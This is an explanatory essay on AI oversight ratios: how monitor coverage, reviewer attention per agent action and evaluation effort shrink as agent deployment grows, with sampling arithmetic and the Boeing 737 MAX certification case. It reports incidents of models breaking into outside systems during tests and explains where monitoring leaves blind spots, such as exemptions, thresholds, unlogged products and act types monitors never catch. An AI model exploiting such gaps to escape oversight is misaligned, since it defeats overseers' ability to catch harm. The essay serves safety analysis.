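# How oversight of AI can shrink relative to deployment

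## What is an oversight ratio, and how can it fall while oversight grows?

Oversight of AI means checking what AI systems do so that people can catch and correct errors and harmful behaviour. Companies do this with human reviewers, automated monitors and tests before release. An oversight ratio is the amount of checking divided by the amount of AI activity. It can fall even in a year when a company hires reviewers, extends its monitoring and tests more models, if AI activity grows faster than the checking does.

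Suppose ten reviewers each spend five hours a day reading what a company's AI systems have done, and the systems take 9,000 actions a day. Each action gets an average of 20 seconds of human attention. A year later, the company has twenty reviewers and the systems take 72,000 actions a day. The company can truthfully say it has doubled its review team, but actions have grown eightfold, so each one now gets an average of 5 seconds, down from 20.

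### The activity and the checks

Most of the activity in question comes from AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by a loop in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. An agent action is one step through a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a word or part of a word. One working session may contain three actions or three thousand, so the measured amount of activity depends on whether one counts sessions, actions or tokens.

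A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before it runs. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, does this by default before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks harmful. It can block actions in real time or review recorded activity later, which is called offline monitoring.

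Evaluations test a model's abilities and behaviour, and developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. By then the developer may have been using the model inside the company for some time, which is called internal deployment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that developers used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before the public could use them. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, also divides oversight by timing, into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents.

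### Capacity, scale and the ratio between them

Everyday talk about "more oversight" conflates several quantities that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee, which includes expertise as well as labour and tools. The oversight achieved can fall short of capacity, since an organisation may have the people but skip the checking to save money or through negligence. Oversight demand is how much checking the work needs. Chan and colleagues ultimately care about the gap between demand and the oversight achieved.

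The oversight ratio is oversight capacity divided by deployment scale. Oversight capacity is the amount of checking an organisation can do in a given period, measured in reviewer hours, computing power for monitors, and the staff, time and computing power available for evaluations. Deployment scale is the amount of AI activity to oversee, counted in actions, tokens, sessions, users or model releases. The ratio means very little unless the kind of checking and the kind of activity are both stated.

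The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* gives what is probably the best reason to measure oversight relative to deployment. Given enough hours, a person could work out whether many of an agent's actions were harmful, but those hours aren't available. An organisation with many actions to oversee has to settle on a budget of time per action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find. By the same reasoning, a change in the ratio does not always change what reviewers catch. A security hole that takes an expert a full day to find will get past a reviewer whether they have five seconds or twenty.

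The ratio also doesn't measure how much oversight a system needs. Chan and colleagues list ways automation could help: AI systems might make fewer errors than people, they leave much fuller records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept. The need for oversight can also differ considerably between similar systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The same ratio may therefore be enough for one system and too low for a similar one. A falling ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight provided is widening.

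Still, most of the current pressure on the ratio is downward. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Meanwhile, the resources needed for checking are not falling in every case. In a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Google DeepMind expects that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them."

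### Three ratios, and what to put below the line

The ratios that matter most for an AI company are human attention per agent action, the share of AI activity that monitors cover, and evaluation effort per model release. Each can rise when measured against one denominator and fall when measured against another.

Human attention per action is reviewer time divided by the number of agent actions. People remain the main check in many places. In a study by Pan and colleagues, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation. The clearest measured case where the choice of denominator changes the conclusion comes from software. Bodkin and colleagues followed code review at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Among pull requests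 (proposed changes to the code) with no detected AI use, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author held at about 80%, so a count per pull request would show no change. But human comments per thousand lines of code, on the changes people reviewed, fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate, and to 36% where AI had traceably helped write the code.

Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Multiplying a median by a pooled rate doesn't give an exact total, but about half the comments per line on nearly three times the code would mean more comments overall. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, so Bodkin and colleagues seem right to call the decline suggestive.

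The ratio's numerator can also mislead, because it depends on which kind of oversight is counted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted the agent more often. Oversight would appear to fall with experience if measured by approvals, but rise if measured by interruptions.

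Coverage is the share of all activity in a stated category that a check examines. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day of 10,000 tokens each, and a monitor reads 800 of them. Coverage is 80%, whether measured by session or by token. The next year the monitor reads 900 sessions of that size, but the other 100 are autonomous runs of a million tokens each, which no monitor reads. Coverage has risen to 90% by session but fallen to about 8% by token.

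The denominator can also leave out activity that should be counted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a security test. Anthropic later explained that the search had missed a further set of transcripts with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. Because the denominator never included those transcripts, missing them could not lower the measured coverage, however thorough the scan was.

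Evaluation effort per release is testers' time and computing power divided by the number of models released. The tightest constraint is often the evaluation window, the time testers have with a model before the release decision. If a developer doubles its evaluation staff while going from two releases a year to six, its effort per year doubles but its effort per release falls by a third. Neither figure accounts for models becoming harder to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing multi-step behaviour costs substantially more than testing single replies, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. The same tester-weeks may therefore cover less of what an agent can do than they did for a chatbot. The ratio also depends on what counts as a release. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models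 that were not yet public, which a count of public launches would omit.

### Leverage and underwriting

The inverse of an oversight ratio is similar to leverage in finance. A bank's leverage is how much it lends per unit of its own money, or capital, which takes the first losses when borrowers fail to repay. A bank with $10 million of capital and $100 million of loans survives losing 5% of its loans. If it had $400 million of loans on the same capital, a 5% loss would wipe out that capital and the bank would fail, even though no single loan had become riskier. In the example of the growing review team, agent actions per reviewer hour rose from 180 to 720 in a year, though nobody chose that level. Implicit leverage is the amount of AI activity per unit of oversight when nobody has set a limit, as regulators do for banks.

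An insurer underwrites a risk by examining it and agreeing to cover it on stated terms. For example, it might insure a warehouse used to store furniture, up to a fixed sum, for one year. If the owner starts storing fireworks there, the terms no longer describe the risk, and the insurer will want to reassess it. A company that gives agents access to its code, with ten people reviewing them, has also accepted a risk, presumably with some idea of how much those ten would have to read. As the company uses agents more, the reviewers have more to read, so the risk changes without anyone formally agreeing to it. Re-underwriting means deciding again, on current evidence and with a named person responsible, whether a risk accepted earlier is still acceptable.

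Unlike capital, which absorbs losses after the event whatever caused them, oversight has to prevent harm or at least find it. Once an agent has deleted a database, an hour of review cannot absorb the loss. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, and "oversight" for work at the level of policy, or after the fact, that often detects and remedies them. In these terms, a permission prompt is control and an offline monitor is oversight. People commonly call both oversight, but the difference matters because even an offline monitor with complete coverage and perfect judgement flags each harmful action only after it has happened.

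Capital is also interchangeable, since any dollar can cover any loss, whereas an hour of review helps only if the reviewer examines the harmful action. Two companies with the same ratio may face quite different risks, depending on what their reviewers examine.

An hour of review becomes less effective as the workload grows, whereas $10 million of capital remains $10 million however many loans it supports. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two automated guards that pass risky-looking actions to a human reviewer, one of them five times a day and the other five hundred. The reviewer who gets five requests reads each carefully. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the other is tired and used to clicking yes, and lets a malicious action through. Even careful reviewers can disagree about what is risky. When people labelled 125 agent actions for risk by hand, they agreed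 only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. The plain ratio therefore probably understates the loss of oversight when reviewers have to absorb the extra volume themselves, because they have less time for each action and use that time less effectively.

### Why the fall can go unnoticed

Reid and colleagues call the end state oversight saturation, in which agent activity overwhelms the reviewers' attention. They describe a sequence in which reviewers first come to trust the automated output and stop keeping their own understanding of the task. Repeated approval requests then wear down their scrutiny until they respond by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the skills the job required. The framework classes this as a silent failure because saturation can set in long before an error gets through. It is based on earlier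 research and conversations with companies, so it explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how common saturation is.

A decline in oversight can go unnoticed partly because reviewers may not feel that anything is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in their work but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that good agents make this worse, because supervisors learn to relax when a system works nearly every time. Having a person check every action is not a workable solution either, because agents would lose much of their practical value.

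*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that a person can remain formally in the loop without the time, expertise or authority to oversee anything, and end up simply confirming the AI's output. This is hard for managers to see too, because the review procedure and the organisation chart stay the same.

Outsiders have even less information, because companies tend to announce totals and new safeguards but seldom the denominator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring now extends to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". That is a real expansion, but most forms of usage could account for nearly all of the tokens or only a small part of them. After the July disclosure, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic to ask which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 reviewed runs covered.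 The total is hard to interpret without those facts. Bodkin and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI do publish figures on how much research work their models carry out and how often people intervene, but that neither has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger a limit.

Reporting only coverage can even reward worse reviewing. With 72,000 actions a day, the twenty reviewers could keep spending 20 seconds on each action and cover 18,000 of them, or 25%. Their detection rate, the share of harmful cases they catch among those they examine, would stay roughly the same. If they instead spent five seconds on each action, they could cover all 72,000. The company could then report 100% coverage, even though the detection rate would have dropped by an amount nobody had measured.

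## How do sensible decisions combine to lower a ratio?

A company's oversight ratio can fall a long way through small decisions by different teams, each made for a decent reason, without anyone deciding to oversee less. The decisions described here are typical, not a record of what any one company did, and the numbers are illustrative unless a source is given.

### Seven decisions and the reasons for them

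The simplest of these decisions is to set the monitoring budget once a year. A finance team does this because it keeps costs predictable and because nobody knows in January how much customers will use an agent in October. If use then triples, the same money has to cover three times the activity, even though nobody has cut the budget.

If the company does let the monitoring bill grow with use, someone will look for savings. Every token a monitor reads costs money, so a company may have it read only a random sample of actions. Suppose the sample is 20%, and actions rise from 1 million to 8 million a month. Keeping the sample at 20% would mean reading 1.6 million actions instead of 200,000, at eight times the cost. An engineer who proposes 10% is still asking for four times the original budget, and can reasonably call that a large investment in safety. The larger sample will also give a better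 estimate of how often common problems occur, since precision depends mostly on the number of actions read rather than the percentage. But the chance that the monitor reads any given harmful action falls from 20% to 10%.

Exempting low-risk actions saves money too. An agent seldom does damage by listing the contents of a folder, and not checking such actions frees computing power for checking commands that delete data or send it elsewhere. Users of coding agents make a similar trade when they write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. But the amount of activity in an exempt category can change later. Activity shifted in a similar way under a different kind of rule in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)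 reports that, in the training work it analysed, the AI chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but a rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Nothing suggests that those other models went unmonitored, but much of the computing seems to have moved to where the rule didn't apply, and an exemption from monitoring could attract activity in the same way.

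A monitor typically scores each action, and people see alerts only for actions that score above a threshold. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, increasing the number of monitored actions from 200,000 to 400,000 a month raises the number of false alarms from about 2,000 to about 4,000. Reviewers with time for only 2,000 will skim or fall behind. Raising the threshold reduces their workload, and they may well review the remaining alerts better. Coverage stays the same because the monitor still scores the same actions, but some harmful ones now fall below the threshold, so no person sees them.

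New products often need their own logging, which means deciding where to store the records and how to protect customers' privacy. Delaying a launch to finish that work can seem disproportionate when the first version has a few hundred users. If the product succeeds, it may have a hundred thousand users by the time the logging works, and until then offline monitors have no records to analyze.

Temporary exceptions can last because nobody gets around to ending them. Suppose a monitor keeps interrupting an urgent repair, so an engineer switches it off for that team until Friday. Switching it back on will take someone an afternoon and might break something, while leaving it off causes no visible problems. A few months later, the engineer has changed jobs and nobody else remembers the exception.

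Evaluation effort can fall when a developer splits one release into several smaller updates. Smaller updates let the developer fix faults sooner and withdraw a change that goes wrong, and a shorter test seems justified because each update changes less. But if testers compare each update only with the previous one, changes that each looked minor can add up to a model very different from the last one they tested fully.

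### How the losses multiply

Now suppose several of these decisions happen in the same company. It starts with 1 million agent actions a month, all of them logged and in scope for monitoring, and its monitor reads a random 20%. A year later there are 8 million actions a month. Exemptions leave 70% of them in scope, the company logs 80% of those, and it has cut its sampling rate to 10%. The monitor reads an action only if the action is in scope, logged and in the sample, so the shares multiply:

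0.70 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.056, or 5.6%

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| In scope | 1,000,000 | 5,600,000 |
| In scope and logged | 1,000,000 | 4,480,000 |
| Monitored | 200,000 | 448,000 |
| Unmonitored | 800,000 | 7,552,000 |
| Coverage | 20% | 5.6% |

The lower sampling rate alone would have left coverage at 10%, the exemptions alone at 14%, and the missing logs alone at 16%. Each team could probably defend its own figure, but nobody proposed the 5.6% that results from combining them. The monitoring team can still truthfully report that it checks more than twice as many actions as before. If its dashboard counts only logged actions that are in scope, it will also show coverage of 10%.

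The growth in activity and the cuts in checking have different effects here. The cuts explain the whole fall in coverage, which would have reached 5.6% even if activity had stayed at 1 million actions. But growth explains most of the rise in unmonitored actions. At an unchanged 20% coverage, 8 million actions would still have left 6.4 million unmonitored, and the cuts add about 1.15 million to that. A company that tracks only the percentage would therefore miss most of the increase in activity that nobody checks. (In practice the two are connected, since growth is usually why somebody wanted to cut the sampling rate.)

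Reversing one decision doesn't undo the effects of the others. If the company went back to sampling 20% of the logged actions in scope, coverage would recover only to 11.2%, because 44% of all actions would still be exempt or unlogged. To reach 20% coverage through sampling alone, the company would have to monitor nearly 36% of the logged actions in scope.

### How fast activity is growing

An eightfold rise in a year is steep, but recent figures make it plausible for a company that uses agents heavily. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Li estimates that worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The chips' raw computing power grew less, by 2.6 times, because the capacity estimate uses an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, as Li explains in *Changing how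 we measure AI chip inference performance*.

Computing capacity doesn't directly measure AI activity, since chips can sit idle, answer ordinary chatbot questions, or run monitors. If a company gave monitoring a fixed share of its computing power, monitoring would grow along with everything else. Hiring is slower than adding computing power, so human review is more likely to fall behind.

Use inside OpenAI has grown faster than that. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, so agent time relative to human work had more than tripled in about two and a half months. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the cost of researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers,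 was recently doubling about every month.

That pace can't last long, since doubling every month for a year would multiply use by about 4,000. Spending may also rise without any increase in the number of actions, because researchers switch to a more expensive model. Willison (2026), a personal blog post about AI, guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The running-time figures are better evidence of more activity, though they don't count actions either.

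Deployment could still grow much more. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, although slow data centre construction could delay this.

### Theories of gradual decline

Safety researchers described this kind of decline in chemical plants, ships and spacecraft long before AI agents existed. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents a model in which people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three limits. The work can't cost so much that the organisation fails, demand more effort than people can bear, or be so careless that it causes an accident. Within those limits, people keep trying small variations. Managers push them to save money, and they look for ways to save effort. Both pressures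 tend to move the work towards the safety limit.

In an AI company, people would quickly notice pressure on the first two limits, because invoices arrive and tired reviewers complain, but they may get no such warning about safety. Rasmussen's explanation is that well-designed systems have several layers of defence, so weakening one usually has no visible effect. How far one person can safely go also depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. An engineer who cuts the sampling rate may assume that the company at least logs every action, while the product team that launches without logs may assume that the monitor covers everything important elsewhere.

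Rasmussen illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and timetable all contributed. The people responsible worked in separate departments and organisations, each trying to keep costs down, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if the immediate cause of such an accident had been prevented, another would very likely have set it off later. Similarly, a company can fix the fault behind an incident and still have monitoring coverage of 5.6%.

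Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle lost in 1986, adds that people's idea of what is acceptable can change. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. As the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

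Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) puts more weight on the size of the steps, since people tend to compare each change with the previous arrangement rather than the original one. One of Dekker's cases is an Alaska Airlines flight that crashed in 2000 after a worn part in the tail failed. Over the years, a series of extensions had lengthened the interval between lubrications of that part from around 300 flight hours to around 2,550, so the ratio of maintenance to flying had also fallen.

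Falling coverage makes such drift easier, because less checking finds fewer problems. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions every month, spread evenly across everything they do. A flawless monitor would find about 20 of them at 20% coverage and five or six at 5.6%. Managers would see known problems drop by almost three-quarters, and might reasonably conclude that the agents had become safer and needed less monitoring.

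Rasmussen doubts some of the usual remedies. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room, and safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. He sees more promise in identifying the limits of safe operation and making them visible to the people working near them. A company can also slow the activity down while its checks catch up. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks and extended its monitoring. But a security incident had already exposed the weakness.

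One objection to all of these accounts is that they rely on hindsight. Investigators who know which part failed can always find small compromises that preceded the failure, yet organisations make compromises all the time and most never end in disaster. Rasmussen himself points out that people practically never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. If deviations are that common, the fact that some preceded an accident does little to explain it.

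Vaughan's answer was to use records from before the accident to reconstruct how the decisions looked to people who didn't know the outcome. That makes the account fairer, but it doesn't provide a comparison with organisations that drifted just as far and came to no harm. Oversight ratios allow a better reply, because a company can measure them without waiting for an accident. In the worked example, coverage falls to 5.6% whether or not anything goes wrong, and the company could record the fall every month. Neither these measurements nor the theories of drift show how low coverage can safely go.

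### When Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft

US aviation is a well-documented case of a small group of officials overseeing a much larger amount of work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new aircraft designs before they carry passengers. It has long delegated some of that work to manufacturers' employees, who know the designs well. This spares the agency from employing enough engineers to check everything itself. In 2005 the FAA restructured the delegation programme and gave manufacturers such as Boeing more authority, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

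A Boeing unit of about 1,500 people came to do most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers. These figures come from the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, as reported in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. That is about 32 people in the Boeing unit for each member of the FAA office, or 60 for each engineer or project manager.

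The real ratio was even lower, because those engineers also had their own certification work. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that they had trouble balancing the two jobs. It also found that the FAA had not yet adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing the delegates, which would have directed the engineers' limited hours to the most dangerous parts of the work.

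The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a malfunction. The Inspector General's office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

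Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Observations, Findings, and Recommendations* (2019). They found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" working on the new design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and concluded that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. According to AIN (2019), they advised the FAA to review whether its Boeing office had enough experienced engineers, "commensurate with the extent of work being performed by Boeing."

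The case supports only part of the argument about falling ratios. The staffing figures cover a single point in time, so they show that oversight was thin but not that it had become thinner. Staffing was also not the only problem. The House committee found that some Boeing delegates had raised concerns about the aircraft within the company but failed to keep the FAA adequately informed, so extra FAA engineers might not have learned of those concerns either. The committee also investigated only Boeing's use of delegation, so the case offers no comparison with other manufacturers in the same programme.

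Some of the evidence predates the crashes, however, so hindsight can't explain all of it. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing. According to the committee, the cases behind the resulting settlement showed that employees meant to represent the FAA had represented Boeing's interests instead.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring changes at the FAA and more staff in the division that oversees Boeing, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. The Section 103 Expert Panel later still made 53 recommendations, based on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. By then Boeing had about 1,000 delegates, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. That was roughly a third fewer than the Inspector General had counted. Delegates still feared retaliation for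 speaking up about safety, so the FAA could not rely on them to report what its own staff had no time to check.

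## When does a lower ratio leave more harm unseen?

A company may check its agents' actions to estimate how often they cause harm or to catch individual harmful acts. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of actions checked, while the chance of catching any one harmful act depends on the share checked. When deployment grows faster than checking, the company's estimates can therefore stay just as accurate while many more harmful acts go undetected.

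### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a share p of an agent's actions is harmful, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks n of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

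(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. It doesn't depend on the total number of actions unless the sample is a large part of that total. Financial auditors rely on the same fact. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, states that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect on sample size" unless the population is very small. In the standard's example, an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no breaches of a rule may conclude that the true breach rate is unlikely to exceed 5%, which is 3/60.

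Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a month. The company checks a random 0.2% of them, or 20,000, and finds nothing harmful. The upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is then 3/20,000, or 0.015%, which allows for up to 1,500 harmful actions a month.

Real checks support weaker conclusions, because reviewers and monitors miss things. If they catch 90% of the harmful acts they examine, the bound rises to about 1,670. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) needed a larger adjustment when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. The rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004%, but theirs was about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only once it had appeared ten times, and they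 allowed for up to ten new behaviours.

The rule of three also assumes that the company decides on the sample size in advance. Testers often fix each failure they find and carry on until they get a long enough streak without failures, which gives them many chances to pass by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure the testers haven't seen, and the bound stays valid whenever they choose to stop. The paper also extends the bound to cases where an AI model does some of the labelling and makes mistakes.

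### The chance of catching one act

Suppose one of the 10 million actions copies a customer database to an outside server. The company catches it only if the sample includes it and the reviewer or monitor recognises it as harmful. If s is the share of actions sampled and d is the detection rate, the chance of both is

s × d

If s is 0.2% and d is 90%, the chance of catching the act is 0.18%, so the company would miss it more than 99.8% of the time.

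An agent that does the same thing repeatedly gives the company more chances. It misses each act with probability 1 − sd, so if there are k acts and the checks on them are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − sd)^k

The chance of catching at least one act reaches 50% when k is about 385. On average, the first catch would come at around the 556th act.

| Actions a month | Checked | Share checked | Upper bound on rate if all are clean | Harmful acts at that rate | Chance of catching one given act |
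|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20,000 | 0.2% | 0.015% | 1,500 | 0.18% |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.015% | 15,000 | 0.018% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 0.2% | 0.0015% | 1,500 | 0.18% |

The bounds assume perfect detection, and the last column assumes 90% detection. If activity grows tenfold and the company still checks 20,000 actions, it knows the rate of harm as precisely as before. But the number of harmful acts could now be as high as 15,000, up from 1,500, and the company's chance of catching any one of them is a tenth of what it was. To keep the upper bound at 1,500, the company has to check the same share of actions as before.

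Small samples work well for common problems. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts question researchers about AI-assisted work, to see whether anyone responsible understands it. If the researchers would fail on a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, however many projects there are. If they would fail on 5%, it takes 90 audits. *Wink* (2026) describes running classifiers on 10% of a coding agent's daily traffic. That is enough to measure common misbehaviour, but even a perfect classifier would miss nine in ten individual cases.

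Rare catastrophes are much harder to find by sampling conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Yet *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. It proposes altering a model to make the failure more frequent, then using the results to estimate the rate in the original model.

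### Shared causes and late catches

These calculations can be badly wrong if the actions checked aren't independent. Suppose the company's 20,000 actions consist of 100 from each of 200 sessions. Actions in the same session tend to be alike, so the hundredth adds less information than the first. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a correction for the same problem with cows from the same herd. It divides the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, the 20,000 actions give only about as much information as 960 independent ones. A clean result would then be consistent with up to roughly 31,000 harmful acts instead of 1,500.

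Detection failures can also share a cause. A detection rate of 90% might mean that a monitor always catches nine kinds of harmful act and never catches the tenth. An agent could then repeat the tenth kind 385 or 10,000 times without the monitor flagging it once.

A clean record in tests before deployment may be good enough for a small deployment but not for a large one, because agents make more attempts as use grows. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start an agent at each stage ten times, and it fails every time. The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

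Even those figures are right only if no hidden cause makes several stages easier at once. Suppose 10% of deployments contain a leaked password that opens both stages of a two-stage task, and the agent always fails without it. The success rate at each stage is 10%. Multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance of finishing the task, but the real chance is 10% because the agent passes both stages in the same deployments.

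The formula for catching an act also counts catches that come too late to prevent harm, which can happen with an offline monitor. When the harm is irreversible, only checks that finish before the action takes effect should count towards s.

### How much to spend on each action

People often worry that AI systems will do things too subtle for any human to understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that cost will be the more central problem. He expects the first AI systems with transformative effects to be not much smarter than people. If a project spent its whole budget investigating one of their actions, it could probably tell whether the action was dangerous. But it couldn't afford to do that for every action, hence the need for a budget per action. On this view, better oversight methods are ones that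 find more problems for the same human time, or the same problems for less. (Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that no affordable budget would be enough.)

The catch formula shows what this implies for reviewers. Suppose they have H seconds in total for N actions and spend t seconds on each action they read. They can read a share s = H/(N × t), so their chance of catching a given harmful act is

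s × d(t) = (H/N) × (d(t)/t)

where d(t) is their detection rate when they spend t seconds. H/N is the oversight ratio, in seconds of attention per action. As long as the reviewers can't read everything, the best reading time is the one that gives the most detection per second, and it doesn't depend on the number of actions. If that number doubles, the best they can do is read at the same pace and cover half the share, so their chance of catching a given act halves.

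The twenty reviewers with 72,000 actions a day could spend 20 seconds on each of a quarter of the actions, or 5 seconds on every action. Skimming everything is better only if a 5-second look is more than a quarter as likely to catch a problem as a 20-second look. That may be true of an obviously destructive command. Neither plan would catch a flaw that takes ten minutes to find, so for such flaws the reviewers would do better to study 600 actions for ten minutes each, even though that is less than 1% of the total.

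Shlegeris also asked for research on when a few expensive judgements are better than many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this in training, using accurate labels and error-prone ones that cost a tenth as much. Buying only cheap labels worked best when the budget could cover at most 64 accurate ones, and buying only accurate labels worked best when it could cover at least 1,024. At some budgets in between, a mixture worked best. The best mix for catching harmful acts may differ, because a model can learn from many labels even if some are wrong, but correct judgements of other acts don't make up for missing a harmful one.

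### How a falling ratio can be efficient

A company can spend more on checking risky actions than on checking harmless ones. Suppose its agents take 1 million actions a month, 50,000 of which could do serious damage, and it checks all 50,000. A year later they take 8 million actions a month, 80,000 of them risky, and it checks all of those. Overall coverage has fallen from 5% to 1%, but the company is just as likely to catch a risky action as before. Paying people to review millions of low-risk actions, such as folder listings, would add little.

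*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 149 agent runs, 81 of them unsafe. When the auditor inspected every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Adding a lightweight filter to choose which actions it inspected cut the inspections by about 71%. The auditor then caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. Many companies would accept that trade, at least where a missed run does limited damage.

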